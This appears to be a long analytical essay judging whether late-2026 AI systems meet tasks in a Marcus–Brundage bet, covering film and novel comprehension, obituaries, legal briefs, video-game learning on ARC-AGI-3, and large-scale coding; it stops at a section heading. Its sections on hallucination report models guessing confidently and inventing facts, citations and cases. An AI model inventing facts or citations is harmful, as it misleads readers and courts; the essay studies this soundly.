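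No one seems to have published a test of the leading models of late 2026 on whole novels that were new to them. This is surprising because such a test is cheap. Karpinska and colleagues spent $3,330 to create their pairs of claims and about $8,000 to run the commercial models. A new version with novels from 2028 would fit easily within the bet's suggested budget for one task.

### Humour, spoilers and inventions

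Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can identify when to laugh during a feature film. The closest research uses shorter material. *SMILE-Next* (2026) covers detecting, classifying and explaining laughter. In one example, a woman laughs because the conversation is awkward, but a model attributes her laughter to amusement. Such mistakes matter for following a scene, though Task 1 is about the viewer's laughter rather than the characters'.

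Stand-up comedy comes closer, because the audience's reaction provides an answer key. *Timing In stand-up Comedy* (2026) describes an attempt to predict, from the previous ten seconds, whether the audience would start laughing in the next two. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions based on information about the routine's text scored 0.554. Predictions based on the pattern of recent laughter scored 0.643, mainly because an audience that has just laughed tends to laugh again. The inputs were fairly coarse, so a leading model that could follow the jokes might do much better. For *StandUp4AI* (2025), Barriere, Gomez and colleagues marked audience laughter in more than 330 hours of comedy in seven languages. Judges could do the same in a cinema showing a new film. People differ about what is funny, so it would be fair to count only the moments when much of the audience laughed.

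There also seems to be no test of spoiler-free summaries of whole films. Existing products mostly solve an easier problem. Amazon's "Ask this Book", a feature of its Kindle app, uses only the text up to the reader's current page, according to Engadget's *Kindle's in-book AI assistant can answer all your questions without spoilers*. A system that works this way can hardly reveal the ending. *MeReader* (2026) describes a similar assistant, which its developers tried on 300 spoiler questions about three old novels, including *1984*. In Task 1, the system has seen the whole film and must decide what to leave out. It could avoid spoilers by being vague, such as by saying that a family discovers a secret, so a judge should also check that the summary gives some idea of the film.

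Invented details are easier to spot. In December 2025 Amazon withdrew an AI-made recap of the first season of the television series *Fallout*, as TheWrap's *Amazon Puts Error-Riddled AI ‘Fallout’ Recap Back in the Vault* reported. The recap placed flashbacks in 1950s instead of 2077 and made up an emotional climax, according to Gizmodo. Amazon had released it despite having good reason to check it. But this was one product a year ago, so it is weak evidence of what the best models can do now with a budget of $1 million.

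A second model could check a summary for made-up details before anyone sees it. *LongNovel* (2026) tests this on summaries of novels and finds that current models are not good enough at it. But the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the leading models. The test by He and colleagues includes multiple-choice questions about summarizing long videos. In the version with sound, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.0 per cent and people 70.8 per cent, a much smaller gap than on the test as a whole. With images alone, the gap was large again, at 56.9 against 94.0 per cent.

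### When the film leaves the answer open

Some questions about films have no agreed answer. One reader of the bet described a holiday discussion about how much of a Nazi sympathizer Baroness Schraeder is meant to be in *The Sound of Music*. Several people there had seen the film more than five times and still could not say. The reader also cited the ending of *No Country for Old Men*, about which Marcus would apparently accept "hard to say" with reasons on each side.

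Another reader thought the killer, Anton Chigurh, clearly murders the hero's wife. Chigurh checks the soles of his shoes as he leaves the house, presumably for blood, and throughout the film he is careful not to leave evidence. This reader wrote that an AI that missed the clue was "certainly not AGI".

The two standards are closer than they look. A good answer would mention the shoes and Chigurh's habits and note that the film does not show a killing, but it could still conclude that he probably did it. An answer of "hard to say" that left out the shoes would be poor, even though it sounds cautious. The judges should therefore give more weight to the reasons than to the conclusion. They should also include questions with clear answers, so that a system can't do well by calling everything ambiguous.

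Current tests are badly suited to questions that are open to interpretation. Karpinska and colleagues reviewed their claims to resolve any that seemed subjective. Bamman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with four options and one right answer, and attributed some human errors to questions where a viewer could defend more than one option.

The example also shows how a model's input can leave out an important clue. Nobody mentions the shoes, so they would not appear in a transcript. If the shot lasts three seconds and the model receives one frame every 56 seconds, it has about a one-in-twenty chance of receiving a frame that shows them. A model could still give the right answer about this film because people have discussed the ending online for years, but with a new film it would have to find a clue like this in the footage.

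### Verdicts on Tasks 1 and 2

On a strict reading, which takes each word literally and allows almost no failures, AI has not yet done Task 1. The best published score on full-length films is well below human viewers' score, and nobody has shown that a model can summarize a new film without spoilers or judge when to laugh.

AI can probably already do Task 1 on a lenient reading, which counts a task as done if a system usually does what an ordinary reader would take the task to mean. A lightweight model with access to picture and sound answered about three-fifths of a set of fairly demanding questions, and the usual questions about characters, conflicts and the twist are easier. Stronger models now exist, and under the feasibility clause a team could spend ten person-weeks preparing one. This is a judgement about what a trial would find, and it is most likely to be wrong about humour.

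Task 2 looks better for Brundage. A strict judge might require a system to match the 97 per cent that human readers scored on single claims in NoCha, across several new novels and with sound explanations. No published result shows this, so a strict judge would rule the task "not yet demonstrated". By a lenient standard, AI has very probably done the task, since models can process whole novels and the best ones already handled long stories well in 2025.

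## Writing obituaries and legal briefs without inventing facts

Tasks 3 and 5 test writing rather than comprehension, and both require AI to write well without inventing facts. Biographies and obituaries must be engaging and, since the amendment, as good as those in *The New York Times*. Legal briefs, the written arguments that lawyers file in court, must be cogent and persuasive.

Marcus and Brundage rule out "obvious" hallucinations in Task 3, but in Task 5 they rule out hallucinating "any cases". An obituary that puts a wedding in the wrong year might therefore pass, since few readers would notice, but a brief with one made-up case fails, however good the rest of it is. Task 3 has the broader scope, because it covers every kind of fact, while Task 5 mentions only cases.

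### Why language models invent facts

Obituaries consist largely of personal facts, such as birthdays and education, which language models sometimes make up. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model made up a different title, and none gave the right year for the dissertation. None of the models searched the web.

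The explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so for each person 364 wrong dates look just as plausible as the right one. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. A model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice the error rate it would have when sorting a mixture of statements, half true and half random errors, into true and false.

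This leads to a simple estimate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a newly pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Newspapers write obituaries of presidents, whose birthdays appear thousands of times, but also of chemists known only to other chemists, whose birthdays may appear once.

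A model can avoid such errors by answering "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right is better than a blank. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the model's expected score only when it was more than 50 per cent likely to be right. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers for training also often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, so a model can get a higher rating for a plausible invention than for "I don't know".

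*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some possible inputs. This has limited bearing on the bet, because neither task requires a system to answer every possible question. A writer who can't find a birth date, for example, can leave it out. The paper also cites evidence that larger models have internal signals of their own uncertainty that developers can use.

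### Searching, checking and leaving things out

The most common remedy is to let the model search for documents and write from those instead of from memory. Legal publishers once advertised that this eliminated hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024; published in a law journal in 2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without such a search, but still between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Those rates include false or unsupported statements about the law as well as invented cases, and the tools tested are now more than two years old.

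The problem has not gone away, though. In April 2026 a US appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers," according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

Having a program check every citation against a database of real cases is more dependable. The program has to look for the decision itself, since a search for the name alone may turn up an opinion in which a judge listed the case as fake. Legal databases have had to find ways to represent these fake citations, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses.

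A program that deleted every citation it couldn't find would satisfy the wording of Task 5 but might leave a bad brief. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the court found that someone had removed the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law they were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up, according to Vaquill. A good system would have to find real support for each point or drop it.

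Developers can also train models to abstain when unsure, for example by using tests that penalize wrong answers. Abstaining is easier in an obituary than in a brief. Readers won't miss the title of a dissertation, but a lawyer who can't find a case on the central issue still has to make an argument.

### What the "hallucination rate" measures

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, publishes the best-known figures. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering partially. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its hallucination rate is 50 per cent, although it gave false answers to only 20 per cent of all the questions.

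The leading models differ greatly on this measure. In the fall of 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reported a rate of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 54. Carbon's two figures imply that it answered about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and fewer than 5 per cent wrongly.

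OpenAI's models guessed much more often. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. These figures come from an earlier version of the test, so they are not strictly comparable with Google's. But the number of correct answers rose only modestly, which suggests that developers can reduce guessing substantially from one model to the next.

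All of these figures are for models working from memory. A system that writes an obituary or a brief can look things up, and its results can then be completely different, as GPT-6 Astra shows.

| Test | What GPT-6 Astra had to work with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Its memory | Guessed on 51% of the questions it could not answer correctly |
| OpenAI's internal test | Not clearly explained | Hallucination rate of 4.2% |
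| Harvey LAB-AA | A set of source documents for each task | 0.03 serious hallucinations per task |

The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which uses 120 private tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company. An agent receives files such as contracts and memos and must produce a piece of legal work. Three AI models grade the work and check it against the files for hallucinations. A hallucination is "material" if it would mislead a reader on a point of substance. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra produced about one material hallucination in every 33 tasks. So a model that guesses half the time when it can't recall an answer may invent very little when it is given the documents.

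Models with access to documents can still invent facts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 0.75 material hallucinations per task, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had 1.68. The bet is about whether any AI systems can do each task, so the best result matters more than the average, but a judge can't assume that all leading models are equally reliable.

OpenAI's figure is the hardest to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the rate on the company's announcement page went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back within about a day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the technical documentation gave "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of questions.

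### How accurate an AI-written obituary would be

There is little evidence about AI-written obituaries. Artificial Analysis and other testers focus on work that companies pay for, such as legal documents and software, so the verdict on Task 3 may depend on the feasibility clause.

The most informative test would break each obituary into claims and check every one against reliable sources. The sentence "She took her doctorate at Leeds in 1971 and married a fellow student" contains at least four claims: the degree, the university, the year and the marriage to a fellow student. If each obituary contains 50 claims and each claim has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being wrong, about 39 per cent of obituaries will contain at least one error. If the chance is one in a thousand, about 5 per cent will.

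The legal results are a rough guide to how well AI could write obituaries, because writing an accurate obituary from clippings is similar to writing an accurate report from contracts, and probably easier. A system that makes one serious error in 33 legal tasks should be able to write most short biographies without obvious invention, provided it has good sources. A second model could then check each claim in the draft against those sources at little cost.

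Getting the sources may be more difficult. Journalists who write obituaries for *The New York Times* interview relatives and colleagues, and the best details often come from these conversations. An agent could send emails, but the bet doesn't specify whether it has to. The judges could reasonably give the system the same notes and clippings that a journalist had, since the task is to write the piece. Otherwise, the system may produce something accurate but dull, based on what others have already published.

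The judges must also decide who a hallucination has to be "obvious" to. A casual reader would notice if an obituary gave a Victorian engineer a degree in computer science, but it might take the subject's daughter to notice a wrong middle name. The most natural standard is somewhere in between, perhaps what an editor would notice with access to the sources and an hour to check. Newspapers print corrections to their obituaries, so a ban on every error would exclude the journalists whose work Marcus and Brundage chose as the model.

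The obituaries must be engaging, but a newspaper obituary is short and follows a familiar form, so it is far easier to write than the prize-level books of Task 7. An editor could test whether AI-written obituaries are engaging by mixing them with published ones on similar subjects and asking readers which they enjoyed more.

### How well AI does legal research

The best comparison with human lawyers is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, collected 200 questions about US law with the help of several large law firms. Four AI products and a group of practising lawyers answered them, and the lawyers could use any tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 per cent.

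The AI products did better than the lawyers on three-quarters of the questions. The lawyers did better on questions that needed more context or judgement, or a close comparison of laws in several jurisdictions. ChatGPT, the only general-purpose product in the test, was about as accurate as the specialized legal products, at 80 per cent, but they cited better sources, probably because they had access to legal databases.

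The study is weaker evidence for Task 5 for two reasons. Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, so the ones that remained may have been better than average. The questions also didn't involve finding material to support a particular argument, which is much of what a lawyer does when writing a brief.

Models have improved since then. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) gives agents a legal question and tools to search case law and the web. An answer counts only if it contains every element that practising lawyers listed as essential, about nine on average. A February 2026 preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro fully answered 20.67 per cent of the questions. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77 per cent.

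Every model did worse when it had to reconcile conflicting authorities, such as courts that had ruled differently on the same issue. The models averaged 20.7 per cent on these questions, compared with 28.4 per cent on the whole test. This matters for Task 5 because the two sides in a lawsuit often rely on conflicting precedents.

### From research to a finished document

Tests of finished legal work also show that a model can meet nearly all the criteria overall and still miss at least one on most tasks. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which also uses tasks from Harvey, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 per cent of the criteria but met every criterion on only 27.08 per cent of the tasks. On litigation tasks, the category closest to briefs, it met 96.2 per cent of the criteria. The agents had no internet access, so the test doesn't measure how well they find cases.

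Artificial Analysis found a similar pattern with its own version, in which one material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero. The best system, Astra for Law 6.2, met 94.4 per cent of the criteria but fully passed 20.8 per cent of the tasks. It averaged only 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so nearly all of its failures must have come from omissions and other shortcomings.

A brief can persuade a judge without making every point that an expert would have liked, so the 20.8 per cent figure does not measure the share of good work. Neither leaderboard includes human lawyers, who would presumably also miss some criteria. But both tests use AI models as graders, and a model may judge poorly whether an argument would convince a court.

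OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes Astra for Law as the company's general model, GPT-6 Astra, with settings, tools and context for legal work. The generality clause should allow this much tailoring, because the underlying model can do much else. The plain GPT-6.2 Astra came second with 15 per cent, so the tailoring helped but was not essential.

Christopher Kercher, a partner at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, built a litigation platform on Anthropic's Claude for a real trial and called the resulting work "far beyond what I would've done on my own" (Fortune, 2026). He had briefed the model as he would a colleague joining the case, which Task 5 allows because its wording doesn't include the phrase "little or no human involvement". But his praise is weak evidence, since it comes from one satisfied user and appeared in an article about Anthropic's new legal products. The same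 article mentions that another leading firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, had recently filed a document containing a hallucination in a bankruptcy case.

### The growing list of invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about filings that contained AI hallucinations. It listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026 and, according to Vaquill, 2,184 by 10 October, an increase of about five a day. Of the October total, 1,492 were in the United States, where people representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

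These numbers show that people often misuse AI in court and that courts increasingly catch them. They don't measure how often AI invents cases, because nobody knows how many filings written with AI went unchallenged. If filings written with AI grew tenfold in a year and bad ones grew only fivefold, the tools would have become more reliable even though the database would look worse. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake citations, which raises the count.

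The database is even less useful for judging what the best system can do. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, only 117 name the tool. Some of the lawyers may have used a free chatbot without search, and they evidently did not check the citations properly. The bet's judges will want to know what a careful team could build.

The court records do show that the two halves of Task 5 are separate. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes Charlotin as saying that some lawyers still win despite hallucinated citations "because they were right on the merits". Those lawyers would have failed Task 5 because of the invented citations, and a brief can also be hopeless even if every case it cites is real.

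### How rare an invented case would have to be

Even a low error rate per citation can produce a noticeable number of briefs with invented cases. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being invented, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 are real is 0.999³⁰, or about 97 per cent, so about 3 per cent of briefs would contain an invented case. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the system could invent no more than about one case in 3,000.

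In practice, invented cases tend to come in groups. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, they submitted copies that ChatGPT had also made up. If errors cluster like this, the same number of invented cases will appear in fewer briefs, and the share of briefs affected will be below 3 per cent.

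A small trial can't establish such a low rate. If judges read 20 briefs and found no invented case, the true share of bad briefs could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But a program can check citations, so the trial doesn't have to be small. Astra for Law cost $7.33 per task in Artificial Analysis's test. At that price a team could produce 1,000 briefs for less than $10,000 and have the program look up every case in them. Lawyers would need to read only a sample to judge the quality.

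### Real cases that a brief misdescribes

A brief can also misrepresent a real case. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of cases. Task 5 forbids hallucinating cases, so on a literal reading only the ten fabrications would count against a system.

Misdescribed cases are much harder to catch automatically than invented ones. A single search can show whether a case exists, but checking what it decided requires reading it and comparing it with the claim in the brief, and lawyers disagree about what many decisions mean. A system with a good citation checker might therefore stop inventing cases long before it stops misdescribing them.

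The judges could deal with misrepresented cases under the other half of the task, which requires a brief to be cogent and persuasive. A brief that cites a case for the opposite of what the court held is not cogent, and it will stop being persuasive as soon as the other side reads the case. A slightly generous summary of a case is different, since human advocates write those all the time.

### Verdicts on Tasks 3 and 5

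On a strict reading, nobody has yet demonstrated Task 3. A demonstration would require a set of AI-written obituaries that experienced editors considered as good as those in *The New York Times*, with sources for every claim a careful reader might question. On a lenient reading, AI has very probably done the task, because the ban covers only obvious inventions and the best models already make few serious errors when they work from documents. The main doubt is whether the writing would be lively enough.

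In Task 5, the ban on invented cases is stricter but easier to enforce, because a program can look up each citation. A team with the bet's suggested budget could almost certainly meet it today. It is less certain that the briefs would be persuasive enough. A strict judge would want a blind test in which lawyers compare complete AI briefs with ones that good lawyers had filed. The published tests cover only research and other legal documents, so the strict verdict is "not yet demonstrated". On a lenient reading, AI has very probably done this task too, since AI products beat lawyers in a blind test of legal research in 2025 and models have improved a great deal since.

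## Learning a new video game within hours

Task 4 requires AI to learn by doing. The AI must learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in the game's world.

"Almost any" means that a judge should pick the games, ideally new releases of several kinds, and allow only a few failures. "The basics" is a more modest requirement. In a racing game, it might mean finishing a lap without crashing rather than winning. The puzzles should not be covered by any walkthrough; a designer could make some with the game's own level editor, for instance.

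### How earlier programs learned games

*SpeedrunBench* (2026) recounts that programs learned Atari games from the screen and beat the best human players at Go and StarCraft II long before language models could play any game. Each program learned by practising a single game, in some cases for the equivalent of many years, and its skill did not transfer to any other game.

*AtariBench* (2026) compares programs trained on one Atari game each with language models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The single-game programs came first in 14 of 16 games. But they can't help Brundage win the bet, because each new game would need a new program and far more than a few hours of practice.

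Unlike those programs, a language model has been trained on text about thousands of games, so it can guess that a key opens a door and that spikes are dangerous.

### How a language model plays

A language model plays a video game in a loop. It receives a screenshot or a description of the screen and replies with key presses or mouse clicks, which a program passes on to the game. The model also writes notes to itself, since it would otherwise lose track of what it had tried.

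The software that runs this loop is called a harness. A simple harness delivers pictures and notes, while an elaborate one may supply maps, search tools or advice on strategy. A judge has to look closely at the harness because its developers may have done part of the thinking. The bet allows some tailoring but not a completely bespoke system.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test on unfamiliar games is ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles on which OpenAI's o3 did well just before the bet. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can use a few keys or click on a square. The only instructions are that this is a game and the goal is to win, so the player has to discover the rules and what counts as winning by trying things.

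The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and their designers tried to make each one different from existing video games and from the others in the set. The first level is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. This design fits the "original puzzles" part of Task 4 well.

The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with a typical successful human. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25 per cent. If it takes 50, it scores 4 per cent, and the testers stop the attempt at about that point. Later levels count for more, so an AI that finished only the first four levels of a five-level game could score at most 66.7 per cent. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

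The human baseline comes from members of the public who played in a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, with no training and only one attempt. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

This standard is higher than it sounds, because the baseline leaves out players who got stuck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that, across the 25 public games, players finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. In one game, 2 of 14 players succeeded. The private games are harder, so an AI that finishes nearly all of them is well above the "ordinary adult" level that Marcus and Brundage assigned to Task 4.

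When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. The grid format may have caused part of the difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4 per cent at launch, cleared every level of five games with similar logic when it received them as short strings of text. The text games did not match the originals exactly, since some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial.

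By autumn, the leading models had nearly reached the maximum score. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results*, and Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest published score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
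| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

In its better setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after it learned to finish the games. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, far below the bet's suggested budget of $1 million.

### Which harness a judge should accept

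The two columns differ mainly in what the model retains between moves. Under the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after every move. The "Provider Adapter", which produced the higher scores for OpenAI's models and Gemini 4 Argon, keeps the reasoning. For OpenAI's models, it also condenses older material when the conversation gets long.

OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was kept. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup made comparisons between companies fair.

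Both had a point, but the higher scores are the relevant ones because the bet is about AI systems rather than bare models. The adapter contains no information about any game, and OpenAI's version relies on features that are also useful for other long tasks. Human players also remember their plan from one key press to the next.

On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, a very large gain in two months. Many reports overstated the gain by comparing Sol's score with the 99.9 per cent that Astra scored with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this comparison, which TNW had made itself.

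Other harnesses include more human help. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. The foundation also published an entirely bespoke "harness" that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that is harder to classify. The harness has the model write down each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. The method should work for many puzzle games but would be less useful in a football game. A judge could ask whether the same software, unchanged, helps with games that its developers had never seen.

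Tools that the model makes for itself, by contrast, shouldn't count against the system, because no person tailored them to the game and making them is part of learning it. In another harness, GPT-6 Astra played a maze game with guards and wrote its own program for finding routes. As the game introduced fighting and moving patrols, the model wrote programs for those too.

### Practice on similar games

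Developers could also raise their scores by training models on many artificial games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code. The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3's private games to be unlike the public ones so that such training would be less useful.

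The terms of the bet allow an AI to practise on other games. People who have played many games also learn new ones faster. *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in AI by training a small model on recordings from 518 web games and testing it on 50 others. The model's average progress through the tasks rose from 14.3 to 31.2 per cent, so some of what it had learned carried over to the new games.

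Marcus would expect such skill to fade as games become less like the training data. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle whether it does, because its games are all turn-based puzzles on a small grid, with fixed rules and a definite solution. Most games that people buy have some mixture of moving cameras, characters, menus, written instructions and time pressure. ARC Prize calls the test "tightly bounded" and does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

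### Commercial games

The broadest comparison with people on ordinary games is less favorable to AI, but also older. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular games from Steam and Apple's App Store, and human testers helped improve them. Seven AI models and 106 people each had two minutes per game, though each person played only ten games.

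The best model reached 8.5 per cent of the median human score. This figure is a geometric mean, which near-zero results pull down sharply. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 per cent of the games, scored between 10 and 30 per cent of the human level on most of the others, and beat the median player on a few easy ones. They struggled most with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaved.

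These results count against "almost any", but they are weak evidence about December 2026. The models date from 2025, and the next generation scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 before later models mastered it. Two minutes is also much less than the hours Task 4 allows. Rerunning the test with today's models and an hour or two per game would be one of the most useful experiments for the bet.

Long public playthroughs provide the opposite kind of evidence, since the model plays a single game and has plenty of time. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished it too, using a "minimal, vision-only harness", as quoted in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Fable 5 therefore had to navigate from screenshots, without the maps that a more elaborate harness might supply.

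Finishing such a long game takes persistence and a good memory, but FireRed is not new. It came out in 2004 as a remake of a 1996 game, and there are many guides to it online. GPT-5.6 Sol could beat FireRed and still score only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness. Finishing the game also doesn't show that a model learned it quickly, since the model could wander for weeks and still reach the end. A judge would need to compare its playing time and number of steps with those of first-time human players.

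### Games that don't wait

Many games keep moving while the player thinks, but Ying and colleagues paused the game every second in their test so that the model could choose its key presses for the next second. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as people, so two minutes of play took roughly half an hour. Without the pauses, a model's character would often have died before the model chose its next move.

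Most tests avoid this problem. ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based because its designers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes. *PlaySuite* (2026), which draws on a large collection of open-source games, also has the game wait for the model. An online match against people can't wait. Some newer tests, including *LOLPlay*, use real-time play.

A model can get around its slowness by writing a fast program that plays for it. Jiang and colleagues used a coding agent this way, and its programs played in real time without calling a model. But the programs received the positions of visible objects directly from the game instead of finding them on the screen. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) reports an average score of just 0.155 for thirteen models that wrote such programs for 16 games. The thirteen models did not include the strongest ones of late 2026.

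If a model plays slowly, "hours" could also mean either clock time or game time. A model that takes 15 times as long as a person would get only 20 minutes of game time in five hours, which is enough to learn a simple phone game. If a person needs three hours to learn a game's basics, the same amount of play would take the model 45 hours. Clock time is the natural reading, but game time better measures how much experience the model needs.

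A good argument for using game time is that slow responses are partly due to hardware, and Marcus and Brundage did not want hardware to decide the bet. But that is no reason to exempt a system from action games, which make up a large share of video games. An ordinary adult can learn the basics of most action games without pausing.

### Verdict on Task 4

On a strict reading, AI has not done Task 4. Nobody has shown a system learning almost any new commercial game within hours of elapsed time, and real-time games remain a serious obstacle. A convincing trial might test a model on 20 games released after its training, including several fast ones, add new levels designed for the test, and compare the model with human beginners.

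AI can probably learn a new video game within hours on a lenient reading of the task, which counts game time and lets the harness pause the game. The best models solve unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than typical successful players, and $1 million would pay for a lot of play. This conclusion is less certain than those for Tasks 2, 3 and 5 on a lenient reading, because it assumes that the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 extends to games with far richer worlds. If the judges require real-time play, Brundage should not yet count on AI succeeding at this task.

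## Writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs

Task 6 requires an AI system to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a plain-language description or conversations with a non-expert. Gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count. Marcus and Brundage kept this rule from Marcus's 2022 version.

At 50 lines a page, 10,000 lines of code would fill 200 pages. Length is no longer the main difficulty, because in early 2026 teams of AI agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler and a million-line web browser. Both programs had bugs, but so does nearly all the software that people write.

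### What the wording demands

The number of lines in a program is a poor measure of how hard it is to write. One reader of the bet pointed out that an operating system kernel or a compiler, which translates code into processor instructions, is far harder to write than a copy of Substack, the newsletter site. The same reader thought 10,000 lines of Prolog could express hundreds of times as much logic as 10,000 lines of Cobol, but couldn't suggest a better measure short of naming a particular program.

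An agent can also reach 10,000 lines by writing repetitive code. The judges could avoid this by choosing programs that had taken competent people more than 10,000 lines to write.

The task is also harder because a non-expert user may leave out requirements. Someone who asks for a booking system for a dental practice may not think to say what should happen when two patients choose the same slot at the same moment. A good programmer would ask, and if the AI guesses instead and gets it wrong, the user will see a bug, even though the code does what the AI intended.

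The rule about libraries plausibly excludes a program whose difficult parts all come from elsewhere. It can't sensibly require the AI to write everything itself, since human programmers use libraries all the time.

"Bug-free" is the hardest term to apply. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* calls it "silly" and "untestable", and instead requires that an AI's program have no more bugs than a human version. The AI may use libraries as much as human programmers normally do, and only has to manage typical projects, such as a website, not highly secure code or an efficient compiler. In July 2025 traders gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2029.

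Metaculus kept the word "bug-free" in its own question, and in September 2025 its forecasters gave a 95 per cent chance of success before 2030. The page for a related question, LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write* (2023), includes that figure. Forecasters gave the harder-sounding wording the higher probability, which suggests that few of them took "bug-free" literally.

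### How rare bugs would have to be

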